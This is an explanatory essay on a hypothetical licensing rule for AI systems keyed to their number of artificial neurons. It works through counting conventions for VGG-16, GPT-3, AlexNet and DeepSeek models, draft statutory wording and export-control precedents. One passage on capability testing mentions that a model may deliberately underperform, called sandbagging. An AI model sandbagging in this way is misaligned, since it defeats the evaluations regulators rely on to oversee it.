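# Licensing AI systems by their number of artificial neurons

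## What a neuron cap is and the argument for it

A neuron cap is a rule that would require a licence for any trained artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a stated number of artificial neurons, the small calculating units that make up a neural network. Anyone could build and release smaller systems without one. The aim is to bring general-purpose AI, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, under public oversight. Narrow AI, which does one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading number plates, would remain outside that oversight.

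No enacted law uses a neuron count, and the idea has no identifiable author. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) surveys the main AI laws and guidelines of Europe, North America and China. It found that the amount of computation is the main proxy, an easily measured substitute for what lawmakers care about. None of the laws or guidelines it describes counts neurons.

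### Neurons, parameters and training

An artificial neuron is a short calculation that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function (one whose graph is not a straight line). Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, came up with it in the 1940s as a simplified picture of a brain cell, as Reitinger recounts in *Neural Networks*, an encyclopedia entry for lawyers.

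Suppose a neuron in a spam filter has three inputs: the number of links in a message, whether the word "prize" appears (1 for yes, 0 for no), and whether the sender is in the user's address book (again 1 or 0). Its weights are 0.5, 1.5 and −3, and its bias is −1. A message from a stranger with two links and the word "prize" gives

−1 + (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1.5) + (0 × −3) = 1.5.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common non-linear function, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output is 1.5. If the same message comes from a friend, the last term becomes −3, the sum falls to −1.5 and the output is 0.

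The three weights and the bias are the neuron's parameters, the numbers that training sets, so this neuron has four. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side and pass their outputs to the next group. A layer of 100 neurons like this one has 400 parameters. Suppose the network gains a second layer of 100 neurons, each of which takes in all 100 outputs of the first. Each new neuron has 100 weights and a bias, so the second layer adds 10,100 parameters. The network now has twice as many neurons but about 26 times as many parameters. Published figures for the size of AI models are nearly always parameter counts, which can be very different from neuron counts.

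A single neuron can make only simple distinctions. Reitinger's example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and a bias of −2. It outputs 1 if the weighted inputs plus the bias add up to at least zero, and 0 otherwise. This is a logical AND, since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. No weights and bias will make such a neuron output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. That takes three neurons in two layers. In the first layer, one neuron outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the other outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. The neuron in the second layer applies the AND to these two outputs. The intuition behind a neuron cap is that the same effect holds at a much larger scale, so a network with more neurons can represent more kinds of relation between inputs and outputs.

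Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large number of parameters arranged in a certain way, called its architecture. Training runs a lot of data through the model and automatically adjusts the parameters. It normally doesn't change the architecture, so after training a network still has the number of neurons its designer chose.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a system, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. According to Heim and Koessler, one NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take about 53,000 of them to reach the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week. Network size is only one factor in training compute. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal digest,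 also lists the amount and type of training data, the architecture and the training method. Two systems with the same number of neurons can therefore have very different training compute.

### The rule in one sentence

With the number set at 10 million, a neuron cap could read:

> Anyone who trains or releases an AI system with more than 10 million artificial neurons must have a licence.

The figure is only an example. A neuron cap is what *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a threshold, a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more regulatory scrutiny. The thresholds that the report lists use training compute or, in one vetoed Californian bill, the dollar cost of training. A neuron cap instead uses the neuron count, and requires a licence above the set value.

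A licence is permission that a developer must get in advance, usually with conditions, and that a regulator can withdraw. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed licensing AI developers, who would have to meet safety requirements before going ahead. A regulator could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its prohibitions, delete the developer's systems and bring criminal proceedings.

A duty to report is less strict than a licence, because the developer only has to tell the authorities about a system and can then carry on. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes an official register that would cover any model above a threshold for training compute, training data or parameters, or with certain high-risk capabilities. A ban is stricter than a licence, because no developer can get permission. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes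 a 2026 US bill that would prohibit superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent the ban.

A threshold set too low does less harm if it triggers a licence requirement rather than a ban. Under the draft rule, a university that wanted to train a harmless network of 50 million neurons would lose time and money but could still train it, whereas a ban at the same threshold would prevent the training altogether.

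### The nearest published proposal

The closest published proposal to a neuron cap is a short post on LessWrong, a forum where much informal debate about AI risk takes place. *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, by a user called "research prime space", suggests lobbying for a limit on model size at "a couple hundred billion parameters". It argues that intelligence brings diminishing returns. An AI with an IQ of 150 could do almost every human task flawlessly, with the possible exception of scientific research, so the world would give up little by stopping there. The post proposes enforcing the limit by building it into the software that developers use to make neural networks, such as PyTorch and NVIDIA's packages.

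Unlike a neuron cap, this limit would count parameters, and no licence would be available for systems above it. The two levels are hard to compare without knowing the network's design. A limit of 200 billion parameters matches a limit of 10 million neurons only if the network averages 20,000 parameters per neuron.

One commenter thought a cap on the size of graphics processors sold to the public would be easier to enforce. The poster agreed, but objected that a cap on processor memory would hurt ordinary people who want to train simple models and would not really limit model size.

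Another reply objected that returns to capability may not diminish at all, because in many applications going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, which cuts errors by a factor of ten, would be an enormous gain. Developers could then argue, with some justification, that the limit was causing deaths from industrial accidents, bad medical advice and road crashes that a better model would have prevented, and the rule would break down without serious and steady pressure to keep it. The commenter added that nobody knows how capable a model of a given size can become, and that the earliest models are unlikely to be within a factor of 10, or even 100, of the most efficient ones possible. Much of the software is open source, so people could remove the limit, or run a large model a few layers at a time so that no part running at one time exceeded the maximum. A cap on parameters would also encourage developers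 to build kinds of AI to which a parameter count does not apply.

The poster accepted many of these points but still believed that some sort of cap was among the most valuable things anyone could do for safety. The poster added that nobody else seemed to have proposed one.

Some of the objections are weaker against a licence than against a ceiling. The objection about accuracy doesn't apply, since a hospital can still have the larger and more accurate model under a licence. Removing a limit from open-source software defeats that way of enforcing it, but the legal duty remains. The objection about efficiency applies equally to a licence. If better methods can make a network of a fixed size ten times more capable, then any fixed threshold, whether it counts parameters or neurons, becomes a less accurate measure of danger as methods improve.

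Others have rejected size limits altogether. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes on his weblog, compared them to "transistor count caps on electronics" and called them pointless. The LessWrong post *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* makes the odder argument that a hard limit could make AI more dangerous. Developers who can always add more neurons have little reason to look for better abstractions, but a fixed size would force them to, much as the limits on the human skull may have favoured abstract thought over brain growth. The argument rests on this analogy with evolution, and its author calls the idea controversial and not well researched. It also depends on the limit being absolute, since the post treats ordinary pressure on size as a burden that developers absorb. A licence that a developer can actually obtain looks more like that kind of pressure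 than an absolute limit.

### The case for a neuron cap

Any law aimed at general-purpose AI has to define what it covers. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, the LessWrong user TsviBT raised this as a problem for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is more capable in general than people. TsviBT also wondered how bad the problem was, since courts already decide murder cases on what the killer intended and believed. A lawyer took up the question in 2025 in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, arguing that ordinary law can tolerate vague terms because society can absorb a wrong verdict. But companies work right up to the edge of a vague rule, the lawyer argued, as multinationals do when they avoid tax without evading it. The lawyer added that a rule that defines what it forbids by its outcome, such as human extinction,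 cannot apply until it is too late.

The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which uses measurable quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. An inspector can check a weight without judging anyone's intentions. The website Keep the Future Human similarly calls for international limits on AI to be "as unambiguous as possible" so that each party can be sure its rivals are complying. A threshold of "more than 10 million artificial neurons" appears to be that clear.

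This supports bright lines in general but gives weaker support to a neuron count. The lawyer would draw the lines around capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, and expects company counsel to find ways around a blunt proxy such as a compute cap. Keep the Future Human proposes limiting computation. The nuclear comparison works partly because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, so whoever controls the material controls the weapon. That reasoning applies to a neuron cap only if general-purpose AI needs large numbers of neurons in much the same way.

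Unlike training compute, a neuron count can be measured from the finished model. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar model on a server can count its neurons without knowing who trained it, on what data or at what price. To find out how many operations went into training it, the inspector has to rely on the developer's logs or a data centre's records. The developer also knows the neuron count before training begins, because the design sets it, and so knows in advance whether to apply for a licence.

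Heim and Koessler assessed the number of parameters, the measure closest to a neuron count, but not neuron counts themselves. They say parameters "can simply be counted", rate the measure high for ease of measurement and for verification by outsiders, and note that it is available before development. They rate its correlation with risk low to medium, one step below training compute. A neuron count plausibly has the same strengths. Whether it is an equally weak or weaker guide to risk depends on how closely the number of neurons follows capability.

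Counting neurons looks better than counting operations for one kind of machine, the neuromorphic chip. These chips imitate the brain more closely than ordinary processors do, with neurons that send brief spikes and compute only when input arrives. Kashif and colleagues conclude that FLOP thresholds are inapplicable to such hardware because its work does not consist of floating-point operations, so powerful systems could escape regulation. They propose measuring energy use and how fast a chip's connections change, but a law could also count the neurons in a spiking network.

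A neuron cap would also mean that the regulator need not predict what a system will be able to do. The obvious alternative is to test for capabilities, but Heim and Koessler explain why this is a poor first filter. It is very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers. A company can pick the tests that suit it, or a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the results come after the developer has spent the money and possibly created the danger. A regulator that knew a system's neuron count could require a licence first and run the difficult tests as part of the application.

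The last attraction of a neuron cap is that it would spare developers of small systems the burden of regulation. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a primer for policymakers, notes that most AI systems in use serve discrete, narrow purposes, despite the attention that general-purpose ones receive. If those systems are also small, a firm that trains a network to find cracks in castings could confirm that it is exempt by checking one number, without a lawyer or a risk assessment. The newsletter Transformer, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, defends compute thresholds on the same ground, as the best available means of reducing the burden of AI regulation.

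### Five premises

For all of this to hold, five things have to be true:

1. Inspectors can count the artificial neurons in a network, and different inspectors will arrive at the same number.
2. The law can draw the boundary of a system, so that everyone knows which neurons belong to it.
3. Regulators can compare different designs, either because 10 million neurons mean much the same in each or because some conversion makes them comparable.
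4. The count tracks generality, with general-purpose systems above the line and narrow ones below it in all but a tolerable number of cases.
5. Regulators can choose a number for good reasons and keep it current as the technology changes.

The argument needs all of these assumptions. If inspectors disagree about what to count, or about where a system ends, the cap is no longer a clear line and loses its main advantage over a vague definition. The commenter who imagined running a large model a few layers at a time found a weakness of this kind, because the trick works only if the law treats each fragment as a separate system. If designs are not comparable, developers can avoid the rule by changing a system's design while keeping its capability.

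A failure of the fourth premise would be harder to notice. Inspectors could agree on every count, and the rule would still cover systems it was not meant for (over-inclusion) and miss systems it was meant for (under-inclusion). The crack detector might need a licence while a capable general-purpose model did not. The fifth premise can hold when a law passes and fail a few years later, if developers learn to get more capability from each neuron and the legal threshold stays at 10 million.

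## What counts as one neuron

The first premise, that different inspectors will arrive at the same count, holds for a spam filter with one neuron but can fail for larger networks. These contain units that are applied at thousands of places in the same image, pairs of sums that combine into one output, and weighted sums with no non-linear function after them. Engineers rarely have to decide which of these are neurons, because their software needs only the sizes of the weight tables. A licensing statute would need to define what counts as a neuron, and for some well-known networks the definition changes the total by a factor of 1,000 or more.

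### What there is to count

The simplest design is the fully connected network, in which every unit takes in every output of the layer before. One that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 pixels might have two layers of hidden units, 300 in the first and 100 in the second, between the pixels and an output for each of the ten digits. That makes 400 neurons, or 410 with the outputs. Textbook diagrams often draw the 784 pixels as circles too, and counting them gives 1,194.

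The pixels do no arithmetic, so they don't meet the usual definition of an artificial neuron, which is a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function. The outputs are harder to classify because a function called softmax usually turns their ten sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax is non-linear, but each probability depends on all ten sums, so no output unit has its own non-linear function.

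A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, uses units that each take input from a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels. The network applies each unit, with the same weights, at every position in the image, so a unit that responds to vertical edges can detect them anywhere. The unit's outputs form a grid, called a channel. An inspector could count the unit once, or once for every point on the grid. Many of these networks also have pooling steps, which shrink a grid by keeping only the largest number in each block of four. Pooling of this kind is non-linear but has no weights.

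Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and feed their own outputs back in, so the same choice arises over time instead of space. A layer of 1,000 units that reads a 50-word sentence one word at a time has 1,000 neurons if each unit is counted once, or 50,000 if it is counted at every step. The most widely used recurrent design, long short-term memory (LSTM), adds a second ambiguity. Each of its memory cells computes four weighted sums. One produces a new value to store. The other three set gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the new value goes in, how much of the old one stays and how much the cell passes on. Each sum has its own weights and non-linear function. An engineer would say that a layer of 1,000 cells has 1,000 units, although it contains 4,000 components that fit the definition of a neuron.

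Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

The feed-forward part is a small fully connected network. It computes a set of hidden units, each a weighted sum passed through a non-linear function. It then takes weighted sums of their outputs to produce a list of the original length, without applying another non-linear function. The attention part lets each token draw on other tokens. For every token, it computes three lists of weighted sums, called the query, key and value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions.

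Only the hidden units of the feed-forward part clearly fit the definition. An embedding is a row in a table, and queries, keys and values are weighted sums without a non-linear function of their own. The attention scores do go through a non-linear function, but they come from multiplying two computed numbers, whereas a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights that training has fixed.

Gates have also returned in transformers. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested feed-forward layers that compute two weighted sums instead of one, pass one of them through a non-linear function and multiply the two results. The second sum needs extra weights, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the parameter total the same. The gated versions predicted missing text better, and many later models adopted them. With the parameter total unchanged, switching to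 this design lowers the neuron count by a third if a gated pair counts as one neuron and raises it by a third if the pair counts as two.

### Counting by unit and by position

A network can apply the same unit, with the same weights, at many positions in the input. A distinct-unit count includes that unit once, while a per-position count includes it once for each position. Both counts are valid, because a convolutional layer gives exactly the same results as a larger layer that has a separate neuron for each position, with the neurons' weights forced to be equal.

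VGG-16, an image classifier from Oxford, shows how far apart the two can be. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, describe a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, which sorts images of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 categories. The convolutional layers keep the size of the grid, and pooling halves its height and width five times along the way. That is enough to work out both counts:

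| Layers | Grid | Distinct units | Units counted per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 64 channels | 224 × 224 | 128 | 6,422,528 |
| 2 layers of 128 channels | 112 × 112 | 256 | 3,211,264 |
| 3 layers of 256 channels | 56 × 56 | 768 | 2,408,448 |
| 3 layers of 512 channels | 28 × 28 | 1,536 | 1,204,224 |
| 3 layers of 512 channels | 14 × 14 | 1,536 | 301,056 |
| Fully connected layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 | none | 9,192 | 9,192 |
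| Total | | 13,416 | 13,556,712 |

VGG-16 has about 13,400 neurons if each convolutional filter counts as one neuron, or about 13.6 million if a filter counts separately at every position where it is applied. Counting pooling outputs would add another 1.5 million to the larger figure.

The per-position count gives most weight to the simplest units. Almost half of the 13.6 million come from the first two layers, which have only 128 distinct units between them. Each unit in the first layer has 28 parameters: 27 weights, for 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, and a bias. Each unit in the first fully connected layer takes in 25,088 numbers. That layer holds about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters but adds only 4,096 to the count.

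A per-position count also depends on the size of the input. When Simonyan and Zisserman tested their networks, they converted the fully connected layers into convolutional ones so that the network could process a whole image of any size. On an image 384 pixels square, VGG-16 has about 40 million neurons per position, with the same weights. A developer could also get just under a cap of 10 million by building the same stack of layers for images 192 pixels square, which gives 9.96 million neurons.

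GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide. The feed-forward part of each layer has four times as many hidden units as the layer is wide, or 49,152, which makes 4,718,592 distinct hidden units across all 96 layers.

The published parameter total is consistent with that width. The attention part of each layer has four square tables of weights, 12,288 on a side, and the feed-forward part has two tables of 12,288 by 49,152. Together they hold 1.81 billion weights, so 96 layers hold 174 billion. The embeddings add about 0.6 billion, which brings the total close to the 175 billion OpenAI reported.

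GPT-3 can take in 2,048 tokens at once and applies every hidden unit to each of them. Under a rule that counts each unit once per token position, it would have about 9.7 billion neurons at full input length, 9.4 million with two tokens, and 14.2 million with three, so it would cross the 10 million line at the third token.

Even the distinct-unit count crosses that line if the law defines neurons more broadly. In GPT-3, counting queries, keys and values adds 3.5 million units, and counting the weighted sums at the end of the attention and feed-forward parts adds another 2.4 million. This raises the total from 4.7 million to 10.6 million, so GPT-3 would go from exempt to needing a licence. Including the vocabulary outputs makes almost no difference, since there are only about 50,000.

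### How researchers use the word

Researchers have no agreed convention for counting neurons, and practice differs by field. In image recognition, the best-known figure is for AlexNet, the network whose victory in a 2012 competition persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons. The neuron figure is a per-position count, meaning that a unit is counted again at each image position where it is applied. AlexNet has only 10,568 distinct units.

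The figure of 650,000 is also hard to reproduce. The paper lists the neurons in each layer, and the list adds up to 622,312. Its first entry is 253,440, but the accompanying diagram shows a grid of 55 × 55 positions with 96 channels, which implies 290,400. Correcting that entry raises the total to 659,272. The 6% difference between the two totals was unimportant in 2012, but it would matter to a company close to a licensing threshold.

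Published descriptions of other networks contain similar errors. The GPT-3 paper's table of model sizes gives one of the smaller versions a width of 5,140, but its 40 attention heads of 128 numbers each total 5,120. The first width gives 822,400 hidden units and the second gives 819,200. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, lists 138 million weights for the 19-layer VGG network, but Simonyan and Zisserman give that figure for the 16-layer one. An inspector would therefore have to count from the model itself.

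People who study language models usually count distinct hidden units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues at OpenAI counted this way when they set out to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 passages of text along with how strongly a neuron had responded to each token, and asked it to describe briefly what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's responses to other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual responses.

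*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) covers 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *mGPT* (2022), a paper on multilingual language models, lists that model as having 48 layers with a width of 1,600. Each layer has four times as many hidden units as its width, so the total is 48 × 4 × 1,600 = 307,200. This count leaves out attention, embeddings and outputs, and it doesn't depend on how many tokens the model reads. *mGPT* also gives the dimensions of a GPT-3 design of similar size, with 24 layers and a width of 2,048. That design has 196,608 hidden units, 36% fewer than GPT-2 XL.

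Other interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, use the word differently. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad, Dalvi and Belinkov, 2020) uses it for each number in the list that a layer passes on. By that definition, the basic version of BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers and a width of 768, has 9,984 neurons, including 768 for the embeddings. OpenAI's method would count BERT's 36,864 hidden units, none of which are among those 9,984.

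Zhao, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) defined a neuron more broadly in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, as a single row or column of any of the model's tables of weights, in either the feed-forward part or attention. They looked for neurons that mattered for one particular language, and when they switched those off, the model got much worse at that language. A definition that left out attention would have missed some of these neurons. Their definition gives the figure of 10.6 million for GPT-3, if each output of each table counts as one neuron.

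These differences do no harm in research, because each paper explains what it is counting and rarely compares its total with anyone else's. A cap would compare them all with the same number:

| Network | Distinct units | Units counted per position |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10,568 | 659,272 |
| VGG-16 | 13,416 | 13.6 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 315 million (1,024 tokens) |
| GPT-3 | 4.7 million | 9.7 billion (2,048 tokens) |

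If the law refers to "artificial neurons" without defining them, each developer could follow the custom of its own field. VGG-16's developers would count by position, as the AlexNet paper did, and report 13.6 million. GPT-3's developers would count distinct hidden units and report 4.7 million. With a cap of 10 million, VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, would need a licence, but GPT-3, which can translate, answer questions and write essays, would not.

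This reversal comes entirely from mixing the two conventions. GPT-3 has about 350 times as many neurons as VGG-16 when counted by distinct units, and about 700 times as many when counted by position. A regulator that used only one convention would avoid the reversal, but 10 million would still be a poor threshold under either. All four networks fall below it by distinct units, while VGG-16 exceeds it along with the language models by position.

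Even under a fixed convention, networks with the same neuron count can differ in parameter count and accuracy. Simonyan and Zisserman also built a variant of VGG-16 in which three layers use units that take input from one grid point instead of a 3 × 3 patch. The variant has exactly as many neurons as VGG-16 under both conventions, but VGG-16 has four million more parameters and made fewer errors.

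### The "neural computer" in export law

One existing legal text defines a device by reference to neurons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, lists "neural computers" among goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) describes them as devices "designed or modified to mimic the behaviour of a neuron" or of a collection of neurons. It distinguishes them by their "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" of many computing components, based on previous data.

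Member countries copy the entry into their own law. The United States has it in the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. A rule in the Federal Register (2018) moved the definition from the general glossary to directly under the entry, because no other entry used the term. The reasons given there for controlling neural computers are national security and anti-terrorism. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) has the same wording.

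The definition sets no number of neurons, so it covers a device that imitates one neuron as well as one that imitates a billion. It also depends on hardware. When a graphics processor trains a neural network, software changes the weights, which are numbers in the processor's memory, but the circuits don't change. On a natural reading, neither the processor nor a trained model stored on a disk is a neural computer. The definition fits some spiking chips better, but it would be little use for a neuron cap because it leaves out almost every AI system the cap is meant to cover.

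The UK list has a second entry, for "neural network integrated circuits", with no definition or threshold. A note refers to a different entry for chips above a certain processing performance. The US Commerce Department did not use neuron counts when it sought to control trained AI models themselves. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), its Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, although its glossary still has an entry for "model weights" that refers to the control.

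Export lawyers have had more success defining another small computing unit, the qubit, which is the quantum equivalent of a bit. The UK list sets thresholds for quantum computers by their number of qubits, beginning at 34. "Qubit" can mean either a physical qubit, which is a single quantum device, or a logical qubit, which is a group of physical qubits that correct each other's errors. The list specifies physical qubits, requires that they be "fully controlled", "connected" and "working", and defines each of those terms. It also makes clear that the control can cover computers that make their qubits out of light while running and discard them afterwards, even though these machines contain no permanent qubits. A per-position neuron raises much the same question, because it exists only while the network is processing an input.

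The qubit thresholds also depend on error rates. A machine with 34 qubits is on the list only if its error rate is no more than one in 10,000, while one with 2,000 qubits is on it whatever its error rate. The drafters evidently did not think the number of qubits alone measured what they cared about.

Wassenaar's method for rating the speed of conventional computers offers more precedents. It leaves out processors that only handle input and output, and it counts an addition and a multiplication separately when a processor performs them together. It uses the highest theoretically possible speed, so the rating does not depend on what the computer is doing. A neuron cap needs equivalent rules for outputs, gates and the length of the input.

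### A definition for a statute

The other terms in the draft rule are easier to define. Mittelsteadt, for example, quotes the definition of "AI system" that Congress adopted in 2020: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition doesn't mention networks or neurons, so the statute would have to define them.

A distinct-unit count is the better basis because it does not change when a user types a longer question or uploads a larger photograph. A per-position rule would need a standard input for every kind of data, and developers could lower their counts by designing for smaller inputs.

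There is also a good reason to leave out weighted sums that have no non-linear function. A count that included them would depend on how the developer wrote the software. When two of these sums follow each other with nothing non-linear between them, a developer can merge them, or split one into two, without changing what the network does. For example, if one unit doubles its input and the next triples the result, a single unit that multiplies by six can replace both. Part of the attention calculation in a transformer has this form.

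With those choices made, a definition could read:

An artificial neuron is a part of a trained model that multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds the results, with or without a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function that depends on no other such sum. If the model multiplies an artificial neuron's output by another weighted sum, that sum is also an artificial neuron. A part that applies the same weights at several places in an input, or at several times, is one artificial neuron. Every artificial neuron in the model counts, whether or not a particular input uses it.

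Under this definition, VGG-16 has 12,416 neurons, because its 1,000 softmax outputs are not counted, and GPT-3 has 4,718,592. GPT-2 XL still has the 307,200 that OpenAI reported. The LSTM layer with 1,000 cells has 4,000. Under the second clause, both sums in a transformer's gated unit count, so a version of GPT-3 with Shazeer's gated design and the same number of parameters would have 6.3 million neurons. The fourth clause matters mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for any one input.

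Two competent inspectors could apply this definition to most networks and agree, but they would need more than the file of weights. The file shows that a table has 12,288 columns and 49,152 rows, but usually not whether a non-linear function comes after it. That information is in the program that runs the model. An inspector who found an unfamiliar model on a server would have to find that program too, or infer the design from the names and shapes of the tables.

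It is still unclear how to count the neurons in some common designs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, 2015) introduced networks with shortcuts, in which the input to a block of layers skips ahead and is added to the block's last weighted sum. The non-linear function is applied after this addition. Because the added input comes from earlier neurons, it is unclear whether the function "depends on no other such sum". In ResNet-50, a widely used network of this kind, the question affects about two thirds of the units. The count is 22,720 if they are neurons and 7,616 if they are not. A further clause could settle the question, but only if the drafters noticed the problem.

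The third clause has a gap too, because it does not clearly cover units reused across layers. ALBERT, a language model that Google released in 2019, uses one set of weights for all of its layers, so each hidden unit works at every layer as well as at every token. The clause covers reuse across tokens, but a layer is neither a place in the input nor a time. If GPT-3 shared its weights in this way, it would have 49,152 neurons counting each shared unit once, and 4.7 million counting it once per layer.

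Some neurons also do nothing. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran a large and varied collection of text through Meta's OPT models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. A developer could delete such neurons to get below a threshold and lose very little. The statute could copy the quantum entry and count only "working" neurons, but then the developer and the regulator would argue about which texts to test, because a neuron that never activates on a billion words may still activate on the next one.

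The first clause contains the gap most open to abuse. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues, 2021) describes small transformers with attention but no feed-forward part. Those with two layers learned to recognise a sequence from earlier in a text and continue it, yet they have no neurons under the draft definition. These were toy models, but one of Shazeer's designs raises the same problem for full-sized ones. It multiplies two weighted sums without passing either through a non-linear function, and it predicted text better than the ordinary feed-forward design. Since neither sum meets the first clause, the second never applies, and a language model built this way could grow to any size with a neuron count of zero. The obvious repair is to count any two weighted sums that the model multiplies together. That would also count the queries and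 keys of every transformer, and raise GPT-3's total from 4.7 million to 7.1 million.

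## What counts as one trained system

The draft rule covers "an AI system with more than 10 million artificial neurons", so even inspectors who agree on what a neuron is must decide which networks count as part of the system. A chatbot may run on one large network, on a large network with a small one in front of it, or on a dozen networks that pass text to one another. Any of these may also be derived from a larger network that the developer never released.

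### Total and active neurons

A mixture-of-experts transformer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in the same layer. A set of weights called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. The network can therefore have many parameters while doing little arithmetic per token.

The Chinese company DeepSeek builds its language models this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Its published configuration lists 61 layers. The first three have ordinary feed-forward parts with 18,432 hidden units each. The other 58 each have 257 experts, and each expert has 2,048 hidden units. One shared expert processes every token and the router selects eight of the other 256, so each token passes through nine experts per layer.

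Total: (3 × 18,432) + (58 × 257 × 2,048) = 30,582,784

Used per token: (3 × 18,432) + (58 × 9 × 2,048) = 1,124,352

Under a licensing threshold of 10 million neurons, DeepSeek-V3 would need a licence if all its neurons counted, but would fall well below the threshold if only the active ones did. It has less than a quarter as many active neurons as GPT-3, a far weaker model from 2020.

These figures count each gated pair once. The draft definition counts both sums in a pair, which gives 61.2 million neurons in total and 2.2 million per token. The router's scores also fit the definition, but they add fewer than 15,000 neurons. The verdicts stay the same when both sums and the router's scores are counted.

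The next generation has the same split. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro, in which every layer is a mixture of experts and the router picks six experts per token:

| Model | Parameters | Hidden units in total | Hidden units used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 30.6 million | 1.12 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 22.6 million | 0.62 million |
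| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 72.1 million | 1.31 million |

One argument for the active count is that it follows the arithmetic done per token. Another is that a mixture of experts is probably less capable than an ordinary network in which all 30.6 million units work on every token. But the active count covers only the units used for a single token, and people use language models to process many tokens. If DeepSeek-V3's router chose at random, each expert would have a 1 in 32 chance of working on a given token, and a passage of 200 tokens would use more than 99% of the experts in every layer. Real routers do not choose at random, but DeepSeek adjusts its routers during training to spread the work evenly.

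The inactive experts also seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. DeepSeek trained Flash and Pro on similar amounts of text, and before any fine-tuning Flash correctly answered 30% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, while Pro answered 55%. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller number of parameters, and notes that Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks when given more time to reason. Pro also has more active units, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the inactive ones. The stronger argument against counting only active units is that a developer could add experts without limit and get no closer to the cap.

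The total also has the advantage of not depending on how finely a developer divides a layer. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them, so that the router can choose from more combinations. Splitting 16 experts with 8,192 units each into 64 experts with 2,048 units each leaves the layer's total at 131,072 units.

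A developer would find it hard to argue that each expert in DeepSeek-V3 is a separate system, because an expert cannot produce a word without the attention parts, the router and the other layers. The argument gets stronger as the parts become more self-sufficient.

### Models that work together

Many chatbots already use more than one network. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the conventional setup, in which a separate small model identifies what the user wants and whether the question needs a web search, and then the main model answers. DeepSeek moved these tasks into the main model to save time. The user gets much the same service from one network as from two.

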